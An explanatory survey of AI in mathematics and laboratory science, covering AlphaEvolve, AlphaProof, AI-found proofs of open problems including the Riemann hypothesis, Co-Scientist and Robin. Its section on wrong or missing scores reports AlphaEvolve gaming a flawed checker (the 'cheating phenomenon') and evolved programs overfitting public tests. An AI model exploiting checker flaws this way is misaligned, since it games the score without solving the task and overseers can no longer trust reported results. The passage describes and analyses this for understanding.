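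At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof then took two to three days on each problem it solved, generating easier or related versions and training on those. Some of the ideas already came from a general-purpose model. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini 1.5 Pro guessed hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

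The following year an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a general-purpose model given extra time to reason, reached the gold-medal standard, and general-purpose models have since proved theorems well beyond competition level. AlphaProof now has a more specialised use. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve to find a new family of Kakeya sets, sets of points that contain a line in every direction. Deep Think proved a formula for their size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

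### What the language model adds

From AlphaTensor to AlphaEvolve, the objective stayed narrow while the proposer's training data became very broad. It is harder to tell whether the breadth helped. Researchers usually test this with an ablation, which means removing or weakening one part of a system and running it again.

The FunSearch results suggest that the language model played a small role. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared models, including StarCoder, an open model built for code, and found that the choice mattered little as long as the model was trained on enough code. They think the model made little use of the problem's context and mainly supplied varied, working programs with an occasional good idea. Earlier evolutionary methods needed an expert to design the possible changes to a program by hand. A model trained on a lot of human code can propose reasonable changes without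 that work.

AlphaEvolve gives its model more context than FunSearch did. This context can include equations, papers and feedback from earlier attempts. The model can also edit hundreds of lines of code, whereas FunSearch's wrote at most 20. AlphaEvolve did benefit from better models. On the matrix problem, results got worse when Novikov and colleagues used only a small model or removed the background information from the prompt.

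Georgiev and colleagues found that the benefit of a more expensive model depends on the problem. On a fairly simple problem about functions, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token, so it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem about Nikodym sets, finite patterns related to Kakeya sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Mixing the two models sometimes worked better than using the expensive one alone, perhaps because the cheap model made more varied suggestions.

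These comparisons all change the model's size and skill along with its knowledge. None compares two equally capable models, only one of which knows about chemistry, history or law. The StarCoder comparison comes closest. It suggests that knowledge of code was enough for small functions, but it can't show whether the same is true for the longer programs that AlphaEvolve writes.

Other experiments keep the language model but remove the evolutionary loop. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) gave each method 64 proposals for a program that divides capacity in a mobile network. Evolution kept improving, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few attempts. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) likewise found that building on high-scoring programs worked better than always starting from the original one. Such comparisons are rarer than they should be. *Lineage Is Memory*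 (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-improving systems for recommendation and ranking, which found that none had been compared with a random search on the same budget.

Some of the loop's successes seem less inventive on a closer look at how it reached them. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The most common change was to adjust a number in the program. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. They also took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and tuned their numbers with a standard optimiser, using 24 trials for each program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run.

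Changes to a program's structure were less common but more likely to raise the score. On these mathematical problems, the language model may therefore mainly contribute a few structural ideas, after which ordinary tuning can produce much of the improvement in score.

Some of the ideas come from the user. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it. Even a small hint could help. In one search for Nikodym sets in a grid of q² points, where smaller sets are better, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets that left out about q log q points. When the mathematicians told it that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, without explaining how, it found several such sets.

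### When the score is wrong or missing

The loop improves whatever the checker measures. For 4×4 matrices the checker counted multiplications, so 48 was a success by definition. A computer also has to do additions and other operations. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) describes an algorithm that uses 204 of these alongside the 48 multiplications, and reports no measured gain in speed. AlphaProof's training also rewards a narrow measure, because it subtracts a point for every step. This favours short proofs, whether or not they explain anything, and does not reward a definition that would help prove other theorems.

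If the checker has a flaw, the search tends to find it. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". In some problems, a function had to be positive everywhere, but the checker could test it only at certain points, and AlphaEvolve exploited this approximation. This requires no intention to deceive, because the search keeps high-scoring candidates, and one that exploits a flaw can score higher than any valid solution.

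A checker can also score programs accurately on its own tests and still be a poor guide to how they will do on other tests. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs evolved for competitive programming problems and rescored them on the contest organisers' private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they attempted, meaning that their public scores rose while their private scores fell. On one problem, two systems improved their public scores, but one gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests and the other lost 1,610.

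Engineers can limit the damage by restricting what the search can change. In the Gemini kernel, AlphaEvolve could alter the tile sizes but not the multiplication, so a bad proposal could only make the kernel slow. Lean gives stronger protection, as long as the formal statement is the intended one.

Writing a good checker can take longer than the search. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but most of their problems already had a precise definition of success in the literature. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Google now offers AlphaEvolve as a cloud service, but customers have to provide the checker. Google supplies other parts, including the language models, the store of programs and the prompt builder, according to Google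 Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*.

In many sciences no automatic checker exists. Novikov and colleagues exclude any task that requires manual experiments. If every check were a week-long experiment, a million checks would take one laboratory more than 19,000 years. A simulation can sometimes replace the experiment, but then the search will exploit errors in the simulation. Often the difficulty is deciding what to measure, and none of the five systems can replace its own scoring rule with a better one.

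### Learning from the programs

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that mathematicians could already have found by combining standard ideas correctly, given enough time. They say it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. Its results on their 67 problems fit this description. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve made small improvements on 23, matched the best known result on 36 and fell short on the rest.

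But people can get an insight from a program that has none. FunSearch first raised the lower bound on the cap-set capacity only from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the program it had written, they noticed that the program treated the twelve coordinates as four groups of three, and that the set it built stayed the same when they rotated the coordinates within a group. They then restricted FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry, which made the search space much smaller. The bound rose to 2.2202, so more than four-fifths of the gain came after people had understood the first result.

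For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed a construction from complicated curved surfaces that even Deep Think had trouble analysing. The mathematicians replaced these with simpler surfaces, added a probabilistic argument, and got a better bound than any before. Terence Tao, one of the four, wrote a separate paper about the result.

This kind of learning depends on people being able to read the program. Language models have an advantage here over older evolutionary methods because they are trained on code written for human readers and tend to write similar code. AlphaEvolve loses some of this advantage when it evolves programs that search for an object, because people may learn little from the final program about why the object works.

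The most surprising case involves permutations, the ways of reordering a set of items. Mathematicians arrange permutations in a network, and the part of it between two permutations is called a Bruhat interval. In 2025 Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three colleagues were looking for intervals with a high d-invariant, a measure of complexity. Adam Wagner of DeepMind ran AlphaEvolve on the problem overnight, and it produced about 50 lines of code. Ellenberg noticed that the code simplified to about five lines when the number of items was a power of two. The group then found that the intervals it built contained enormous hypercubes, the higher-dimensional relatives of the cube.

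AlphaEvolve found the example while searching with a narrow goal. Nobody had asked it for hypercubes, and its score did not depend on them, but people who knew the subject recognised that the example answered a different question. Williamson told Quanta Magazine that the structure had been "sitting there for 50 years in front of our nose". Hypercubes are an old concept, so the discovery falls short of a conceptual breakthrough, but like the murmurations of elliptic curves, it gave mathematicians something new to explain.

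## Open mathematical problems solved by general-purpose models

AlphaEvolve needs someone to turn the problem into a score, and AlphaProof needs it stated in Lean. In 2026 people began giving open problems to general-purpose models in ordinary language and getting back proofs and counterexamples. Four of the results, from May to November, range from a formula a few lines long to a proof that nobody yet fully understands, and they differ in how much of the mathematics came from people.

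### Unit distances

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if its spacing is right. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways (1² + 8² and 4² + 7²), so a point in a grid of whole-number coordinates has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts those 16 one unit away, which makes about eight pairs per point. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in many more ways, so larger grids can have more pairs per point, but the increase is slower than any fixed power of n, even n^0.001. Erdős conjectured that the same limit holds for every arrangement.

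OpenAI announced on 20 May that an unreleased model had found a counterexample. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the model used algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the ordinary whole numbers, and nobody had successfully applied it to this problem before. In the new arrangements, the number of pairs per point grows like a fixed power of n. Will Sawin soon showed that the power can be 0.014. By that formula, the arrangements have more pairs per point than even the small grid above only beyond about 10^64 points, but the conjecture concerned what happens as n grows without limit.

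People at OpenAI chose the problem, and the model produced the construction. Nine mathematicians then vouched for the proof in a companion paper and gave a streamlined version. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the original proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". He left open whether the model had made a conceptual leap or followed a route that people had neglected.

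This is a Category A result in Shalyt and colleagues' scheme, a new answer to a question that Erdős had already stated exactly. Within days, four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, and this is better evidence of a new idea. The conjecture held that any set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products, but they found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than expected.

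### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map moves each point of space to a new position whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. Its Jacobian determinant is the factor by which the map scales a tiny volume at each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map cannot flatten any small region, but it might still send two distant points to the same place. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that this cannot happen when the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere.

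On 19 July, during the World Cup final, the mathematician Akhil Mathew asked Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, about finding a counterexample. Alpöge passed the question to Claude Fable, one of the company's general-purpose models. The model replied with a map from (x, y, z) to (P, Q, R), given in 观察者网's *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), a Chinese news article. With u and w as abbreviations for two expressions that recur in it, the map is:

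```
u = 1 + xy
w = u²z + y²(3u + 1)

P = uw
Q = y + 3xw
R = x(2 − 3xy − x²z)
```

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map doubles every small volume and reverses its orientation. Yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check these three values by hand, and computer algebra quickly confirms the determinant. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that other people had verified the result by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning.

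Mathew made a small but useful contribution by asking for a counterexample when mathematicians had spent decades looking for a proof. The answer uses polynomial algebra throughout and, unlike the unit distance construction, does not visibly borrow from a distant field. It belongs in Category A more clearly than the unit distance result does, because the formula alone does not explain why Keller's condition fails to prevent folding. It also leaves the two-dimensional case open.

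### Two-thirds of the zeros

The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers, which mathematicians draw as points in a plane. Its zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are spread. Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros relevant to the primes lie on one vertical line. Before August 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do.

Anthropic reported that month that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (copies of the model working on separate parts), which ran thousands of numerical tests on known zeros. He mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going".

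Claude's result joins two lines of work in analytic number theory. The first uses techniques that Hugh Montgomery introduced in 1973 to study the zeros. They originally required assuming the Riemann hypothesis, but recent papers by Aryan, and by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, removed that assumption. The second is based on a quadratic form that Enrico Bombieri constructed in a paper published in 2000. The form takes positive values in directions that come from zeros on the line and negative values in directions that come from zeros off it.

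Claude could then use a standard inequality to bound the number of directions without locating any zeros. If r non-zero numbers have sum S and their squares have sum T, then r is at least S²/T. For example, if the numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, there must be at least five of them. Calculations with primes give the two sums. Anthropic says the decisive step was treating zeros on and off the line together, when the natural approach was to separate them.

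Before anyone else looked at the result, Claude's subagents searched 54 papers for earlier versions of it and proved it again from scratch. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, also at Anthropic, then studied the proof. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, also examined it, and Claude and another employee formally verified it in Lean. The new percentage is a Category A result, an improvement to a number that specialists had been raising for decades. This is the best of the four cases for judging what a model can do without mathematical guidance, because Sumner gave almost none.

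### The Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. In October OpenAI published a different kind of partial result. Riemann's hypothesis places all the relevant zeros on the line at ½, and OpenAI's result shows that none lie to the right of 7/8, according to 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), a Chinese survey of the release. For more than a century nobody had ruled out zeros to the right of any such line. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses, Tim Santens wrote that he had considered such a theorem "complete science fiction". Six weeks later Alpöge announced a proof of the whole hypothesis.

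The Riemann hypothesis has an equivalent form that involves only primes. The von Mangoldt sum up to X adds log p for every prime p, and again for every higher power of p, up to X. The total is always close to X. If the hypothesis is true, the total never differs from X by much more than √X, which is 1,000 when X is a million.

Alpöge describes his proof as a descendant of an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for a related problem. That problem includes estimating how many solutions an elliptic curve's equation has in remainders after division by a prime p, the counts behind murmurations. This number is about p, and the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis limits its difference from p to a fixed multiple of √p.

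Stepanov bounded the number of solutions, N, without finding any of them. He constructed a polynomial that is not zero everywhere but has a root, repeated m times, at each solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeats, so N is at most D/m. If D is 1,050 and m is 10, there are at most 105 solutions. Forcing the polynomial to have so many roots makes its degree larger than ideal, but dividing by m shrinks the excess, so a high multiplicity m gives a sharp bound.

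Mathematicians can check whether a polynomial has a repeated root by differentiating it. For example, (x − 3)² is zero at 3, and so is its derivative. Whole numbers have no derivative that works in this way, so anyone who wanted to use Stepanov's argument on the primes themselves had no obvious substitute for multiplicity.

Alpöge had hoped since his student days to work on the problem, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. By his account, the proof began with two different ideas that worked together in a simplified version of the problem. One of them was new in itself and gave a very simple proof of a celebrated relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge guided the work from the simplified version to the corresponding situation in number theory. He had also recognised a version of Stepanov's argument, without the multiplicity, in a result that OpenAI had published.

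Alpöge and Claude got their substitute for multiplicity from theta lifts. An automorphic form is a highly symmetric function, and a theta lift turns an automorphic form with one group of symmetries into a form with another. Once they had the equivalent of multiplicity two, Alpöge was confident that more lifts would give the equivalent of higher multiplicities. For a von Mangoldt sum up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X theta lifts, each standing in for one more repetition. For the primes up to a million, that is a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

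By then Claude was doing mathematics that Alpöge did not know well. He says he has little mastery of the kind of automorphic forms involved, and that some of his description paraphrases Claude's summary. The proof also uses Fourier analysis, the geometry of equations over finite number systems, and elliptic curves with extra symmetry. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

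This collaboration was very different from Sumner's. Alpöge chose which old argument to imitate and where to look for its counterpart, and he worked with the model for months. Nobody has tried to reproduce the proof with the same model and a less expert partner, so nobody can say how much his choices mattered. They look important because they narrowed the search before Claude's knowledge of automorphic forms became decisive.

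### Checking the proof and understanding it

Alpöge had no readable paper to publish. Claude's written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and its first theorem began with the observation that any number other than ½ is larger or smaller than ½. He released only the Lean code, which is about 17 million lines long. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written.

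Volunteers checked the proof within a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes. Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The volunteers ran these checks on an inert copy so that malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

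The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The code also proves the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, under 0.5% of the original length, which also passed Rubinstein's checks.

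Mathematicians are only beginning to understand why the theorem is true. Rubinstein wrote a guide to the zeta function case with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two other estimates. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and does not prove any of them outright. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Under its rules, the Clay Mathematics Institute cannot award its $1 million prize until mathematicians understand and broadly accept the proof, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports.

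The theorem itself is a Category A result despite its fame, because mathematicians had been asking the questions that follow from it for over a century. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that they had already proved hundreds of statements that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". The proof makes those statements unconditional.

If the chain of theta lifts amounts to a general notion of multiplicity for whole numbers, it would be a conceptual breakthrough, because mathematicians could then ask which other arguments about polynomials carry over to the integers. But the chain may work only for this problem, or a shorter proof may make it unnecessary. Alpöge expects massive simplifications to the proof.

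### Quantum fields, quantum computers and elliptic curves

Two other proofs from the same autumn settled questions about the foundations of physics and computing. Physicists describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force with Yang–Mills theory, but mathematicians had never shown that its quantum version is well defined in four dimensions. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that the theory without matter particles is well defined. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, called the mass gap, is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. It was still open in late November.

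A committee of five outside experts accepted the existence proof. However, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues criticised OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier human work it builds on. A similar argument arose in September, when 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Kakaes wrote in Quanta Magazine about the long human research programme that had made that result possible. These disputes also affect how much originality to credit to the models, since a proof looks more inventive when readers cannot see the earlier work behind it. The Yang–Mills proof is also in Category A, because physicists already had the theory and mathematicians had already posed the question.

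The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns how much of its input an algorithm must read. In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved it with a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day. For yes-or-no questions, the theorem means that on most random inputs a quantum computer cannot get by with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that experts have gone through the proof and understood it. Unlike with the Riemann proof, researchers can already look for ideas in it to reuse.

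AI has so far mostly extended a human idea in the search for elliptic curves of high rank. In 2006, Noam Elkies pioneered a technique that starts from families of curves whose ranks are already high and looks for members with even higher rank. AI-assisted searches using his technique raised the record from a rank of at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The new curves are valuable examples, but mathematicians still do not know whether ranks have an upper limit.

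### How many problems, and of what kind?

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often AI succeeds, so *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by the blogger djbinder (2026), ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many have been solved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025, when at most four were solved in any year.

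The same analysis tested the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which may need luck and persistence more than theory. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the previous decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%. Counterexamples like the unit distance and Jacobian results are therefore not typical of what AI finds.

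Unlike lists of successes, that release also shows how often the model failed. OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems, and the model produced results on 372, or roughly one in eleven. About 63% of these results were full solutions, and another 27% settled special cases. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. They estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000, based on about three hours of ordinary computing for a paid chatbot.

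Until November, it was fair to ask whether the models were solving only famous problems that happened to suit them. The Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain this way, because people had named it decades in advance as the test that would matter. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this argument from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Ranking problems by mentions is reasonably objective and favours questions that many mathematicians care about, but a problem can only appear on the list after someone has stated it and others have taken it up. A new definition that opened up a field would not count. The figures measure how well AI answers questions that mathematicians have already formulated, and that has improved enormously.

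### New ideas or old tools?

Many mathematicians see real invention in the results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that there are clever new ideas in all 372 October papers and has no doubt that experts who understood these ideas could use them in new ways. He is very unlikely to have studied every paper, but some specialists have looked closely at results in their own areas. For example, one of Roman Sauer's favourite tricks is to replace a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He wrote in the collection by Proofs and Prompts that two of OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions apply this trick, and later papers based on it, to extremely different problems.

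A sceptic could cite the same example, because the trick was Sauer's and the model found where else it would work. The August result on zeta zeros also came from applying an existing trick to a new problem. Zador's judgement that the Riemann proof needed no new kind of mathematics supports the sceptic too.

The mathematician Daniel Litt gives a good reason not to draw too sharp a line between known and new techniques. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, he said that models had not really solved problems that required creativity. But he also placed known and new techniques on a continuum, because a new technique is arguably a hundred different things put together in some way. A few months later he described the unit distance proof as the first autonomous AI result that interested him for its own sake. If Litt is right about the continuum, the objection that a proof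 only combined known tools would also count against a good deal of human mathematics. A chain of √X theta lifts is a surprising construction even though the theta lift is a known tool.

Other critics care less about where the ideas came from than about whether anyone can follow them. Melissa Lee of Monash University, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among OpenAI's solutions and tried to read the paper. He told her that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". An unintelligible paper can contain a correct proof and even a good idea, but the idea can't change how people think about the subject until someone extracts it.

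In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) argued in April that the whole point of mathematics is what William Thurston called "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. His example is one of his own best theorems, which takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. Most of the conceptual work went into the preliminaries. A model that received the finished definitions and proved the theorem would get credit for solving the problem, even though Bessis had already done the difficult part.

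Of the four main cases, the unit distance proof has the best claim to a new idea when judged by the questions people can now ask, because mathematicians used related techniques on another problem within days. That problem, though, was an old conjecture with an exact statement. All four cases began with people asking for an answer to an existing question, not with a model proposing a new object of study.

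Aaronson mentions, without recommending it, another way the ideas could spread, in which people leave the understanding to AI models as well. A concept buried in a long proof might then shape the questions that models pursue before any person had grasped it. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Gowers similarly worries that within a decade or two the mathematical literature could expand enormously while no human community truly understands it.

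## Proposing hypotheses and testing them in the laboratory

Volunteers needed only a day to check the Riemann proof with Lean, but no such program can check an idea about leukaemia. Biologists have to grow the cells, add the drug and measure how many survive, so a laboratory can test only a few of the ideas a language model can produce in an afternoon. Systems for the experimental sciences therefore do most of their searching before the experiment, using language models to judge which ideas are worth testing.

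### How Co-Scientist ranks ideas

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents that all run on the same general-purpose model, Gemini 2.0 in the published tests. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language, with any constraints on the answer. A generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between experts. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis as a referee would. It quickly discards obvious failures, searches the literature on the rest, and can break a hypothesis into its assumptions to check them separately.

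The literature search makes a large difference to the reflection agent's novelty scores. Gottweis and colleagues gave the agent ideas that scientists had already published, which should have scored low. The ideas averaged 6.14 out of 10 without the search and 2.38 with it.

A ranking agent then runs a tournament, comparing hypotheses two at a time and rating them with the Elo system from chess. Every hypothesis starts with 1,200 points and gains points by winning, with more for beating a higher-rated opponent. In standard Elo, a hypothesis rated A beats one rated B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), so one with a 200-point lead wins about three matches in four. The agent compares the top hypotheses through simulated debates of several turns, and the others in a single turn.

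An evolution agent combines, simplifies or repairs the winning hypotheses. The new versions compete in the tournament alongside the originals, so a bad revision cannot eliminate a good idea. Another agent summarises the faults that reviewers keep finding, and Co-Scientist adds this summary to every agent's instructions without changing the model itself. For example, if most reviews of drugs for a nerve disease mention that a drug may not get from the blood into the brain, all later reviews will check whether it can. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), most of the computation goes into verifying hypotheses. The scientist then receives a ranked list and decides which hypotheses to test.

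This is close to AlphaEvolve's loop, except that the score comes from a language model. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that idea tournaments "reduce to one model grading another". In Co-Scientist, Gemini both generates the ideas and grades them. The ratings rose with more computing time across 203 research goals, but this shows only that Gemini preferred the later ideas.

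Human experts were less impressed when they ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three ordinary language models on 11 goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would have given each system an average of 2.5.

### Old drugs for leukaemia

Gottweis and colleagues also had some of the ideas tested in laboratories. In one project, people chose the task of finding existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs to search. Oncologists reviewed its 30 top candidates and picked five for tests on cells in dishes. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells.

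The most potent was binimetinib, a melanoma drug, which halved the growth of some leukaemia cells at a concentration of only 2 nanomolar. Doctors had already tried it on leukaemia patients in a phase II trial, with limited success. Co-Scientist's new idea was to give it earlier in the disease, which can't be tested on cells in a dish.

The researchers then set Co-Scientist the harder task of finding drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts gave no feedback while it drew up its list. They then chose three drugs from the list, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar, while halving the growth of the non-leukaemia control cells took 180 nanomolar. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise this 18-fold gap. But two of the other three leukaemia cell types required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 slowed the control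 cells at a lower concentration than it did these cancers.

KIRA6 was a new suggestion for this leukaemia, though not a large step beyond the literature. According to Co-Scientist's own review, the protein that KIRA6 blocks had already been studied in this disease. An expert spent under an hour writing the goal for the leukaemia work and about three hours choosing what to test.

In a separate project on liver scarring, Co-Scientist proposed three targets among the proteins that control gene activity, and drugs for each. Two of the drugs reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. One of them, vorinostat, was already approved as a cancer drug, so the useful connection was between cancer treatment and liver disease.

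### A question that already had an answer

The best-known test of Co-Scientist concerned pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which carry genes for antibiotic resistance between bacteria. They travel in protein shells like those of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage usually infects only a narrow range of bacteria, yet identical cf-PICIs occur in very different species. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London had found the reason in experiments they had not yet published. The shells attach to tails from different phages, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter.

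Penadés and Costa gave Co-Scientist the question and a little background. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs use the tails of different phages. In Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, Costa said he had been stuck in one way of thinking. Penadés thought that the system had combined findings from the literature and inferred what should come next.

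Such hypotheses can be valuable. King gives the example of Don Swanson, who in 1986 connected research on fish oil with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, although no publication had linked the two. The phage-tail hypothesis was likewise new in print but largely implicit in earlier work. The test also left out one of the hardest parts of the research, choosing the question. Penadés and Costa had picked one that they knew had a neat answer, and Penadés called asking the question "the most valuable thing".

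### Robin and the laboratory's reply

In Co-Scientist's published tests, the system proposes hypotheses and the tests end when people check them. Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, also analyses the results and uses them to propose the next experiment. It runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026).

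Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) prompted their AI system, Robin, with the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten possible mechanisms, each with a laboratory test. It settled on helping the cells behind the retina clear away debris, a process called phagocytosis. After reading about 400 more papers, it suggested 30 existing drugs. The researchers tested the top five, and one, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis.

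Robin then recommended measuring which genes the drug affected. It analyzed the results and found that the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells, had tripled. Robin also proposed a second round of drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that blocks the same enzymes as Y-27632. Robin's analysis showed a 7.5-fold increase in phagocytosis, but a human analysis showed only a 1.75-fold increase.

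The final paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026) report that the team also confirmed results in cells taken from human retinas. Robin proposed a second drug, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), Robin produced every hypothesis and experimental direction in the main text, and nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease.

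That claim may be true, but earlier papers had come close to the idea. Robin's literature search had included one showing that Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in these same retinal cells. Another paper, *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway*, had tested ripasudil on the same cell type and cited macular degeneration as a reason the result mattered, though it studied inflammation. Robin chose which mechanism to target in a disease that people had picked, so it had more control over the question than Co-Scientist had in the phage test.

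### Kosmos and the meaning of results

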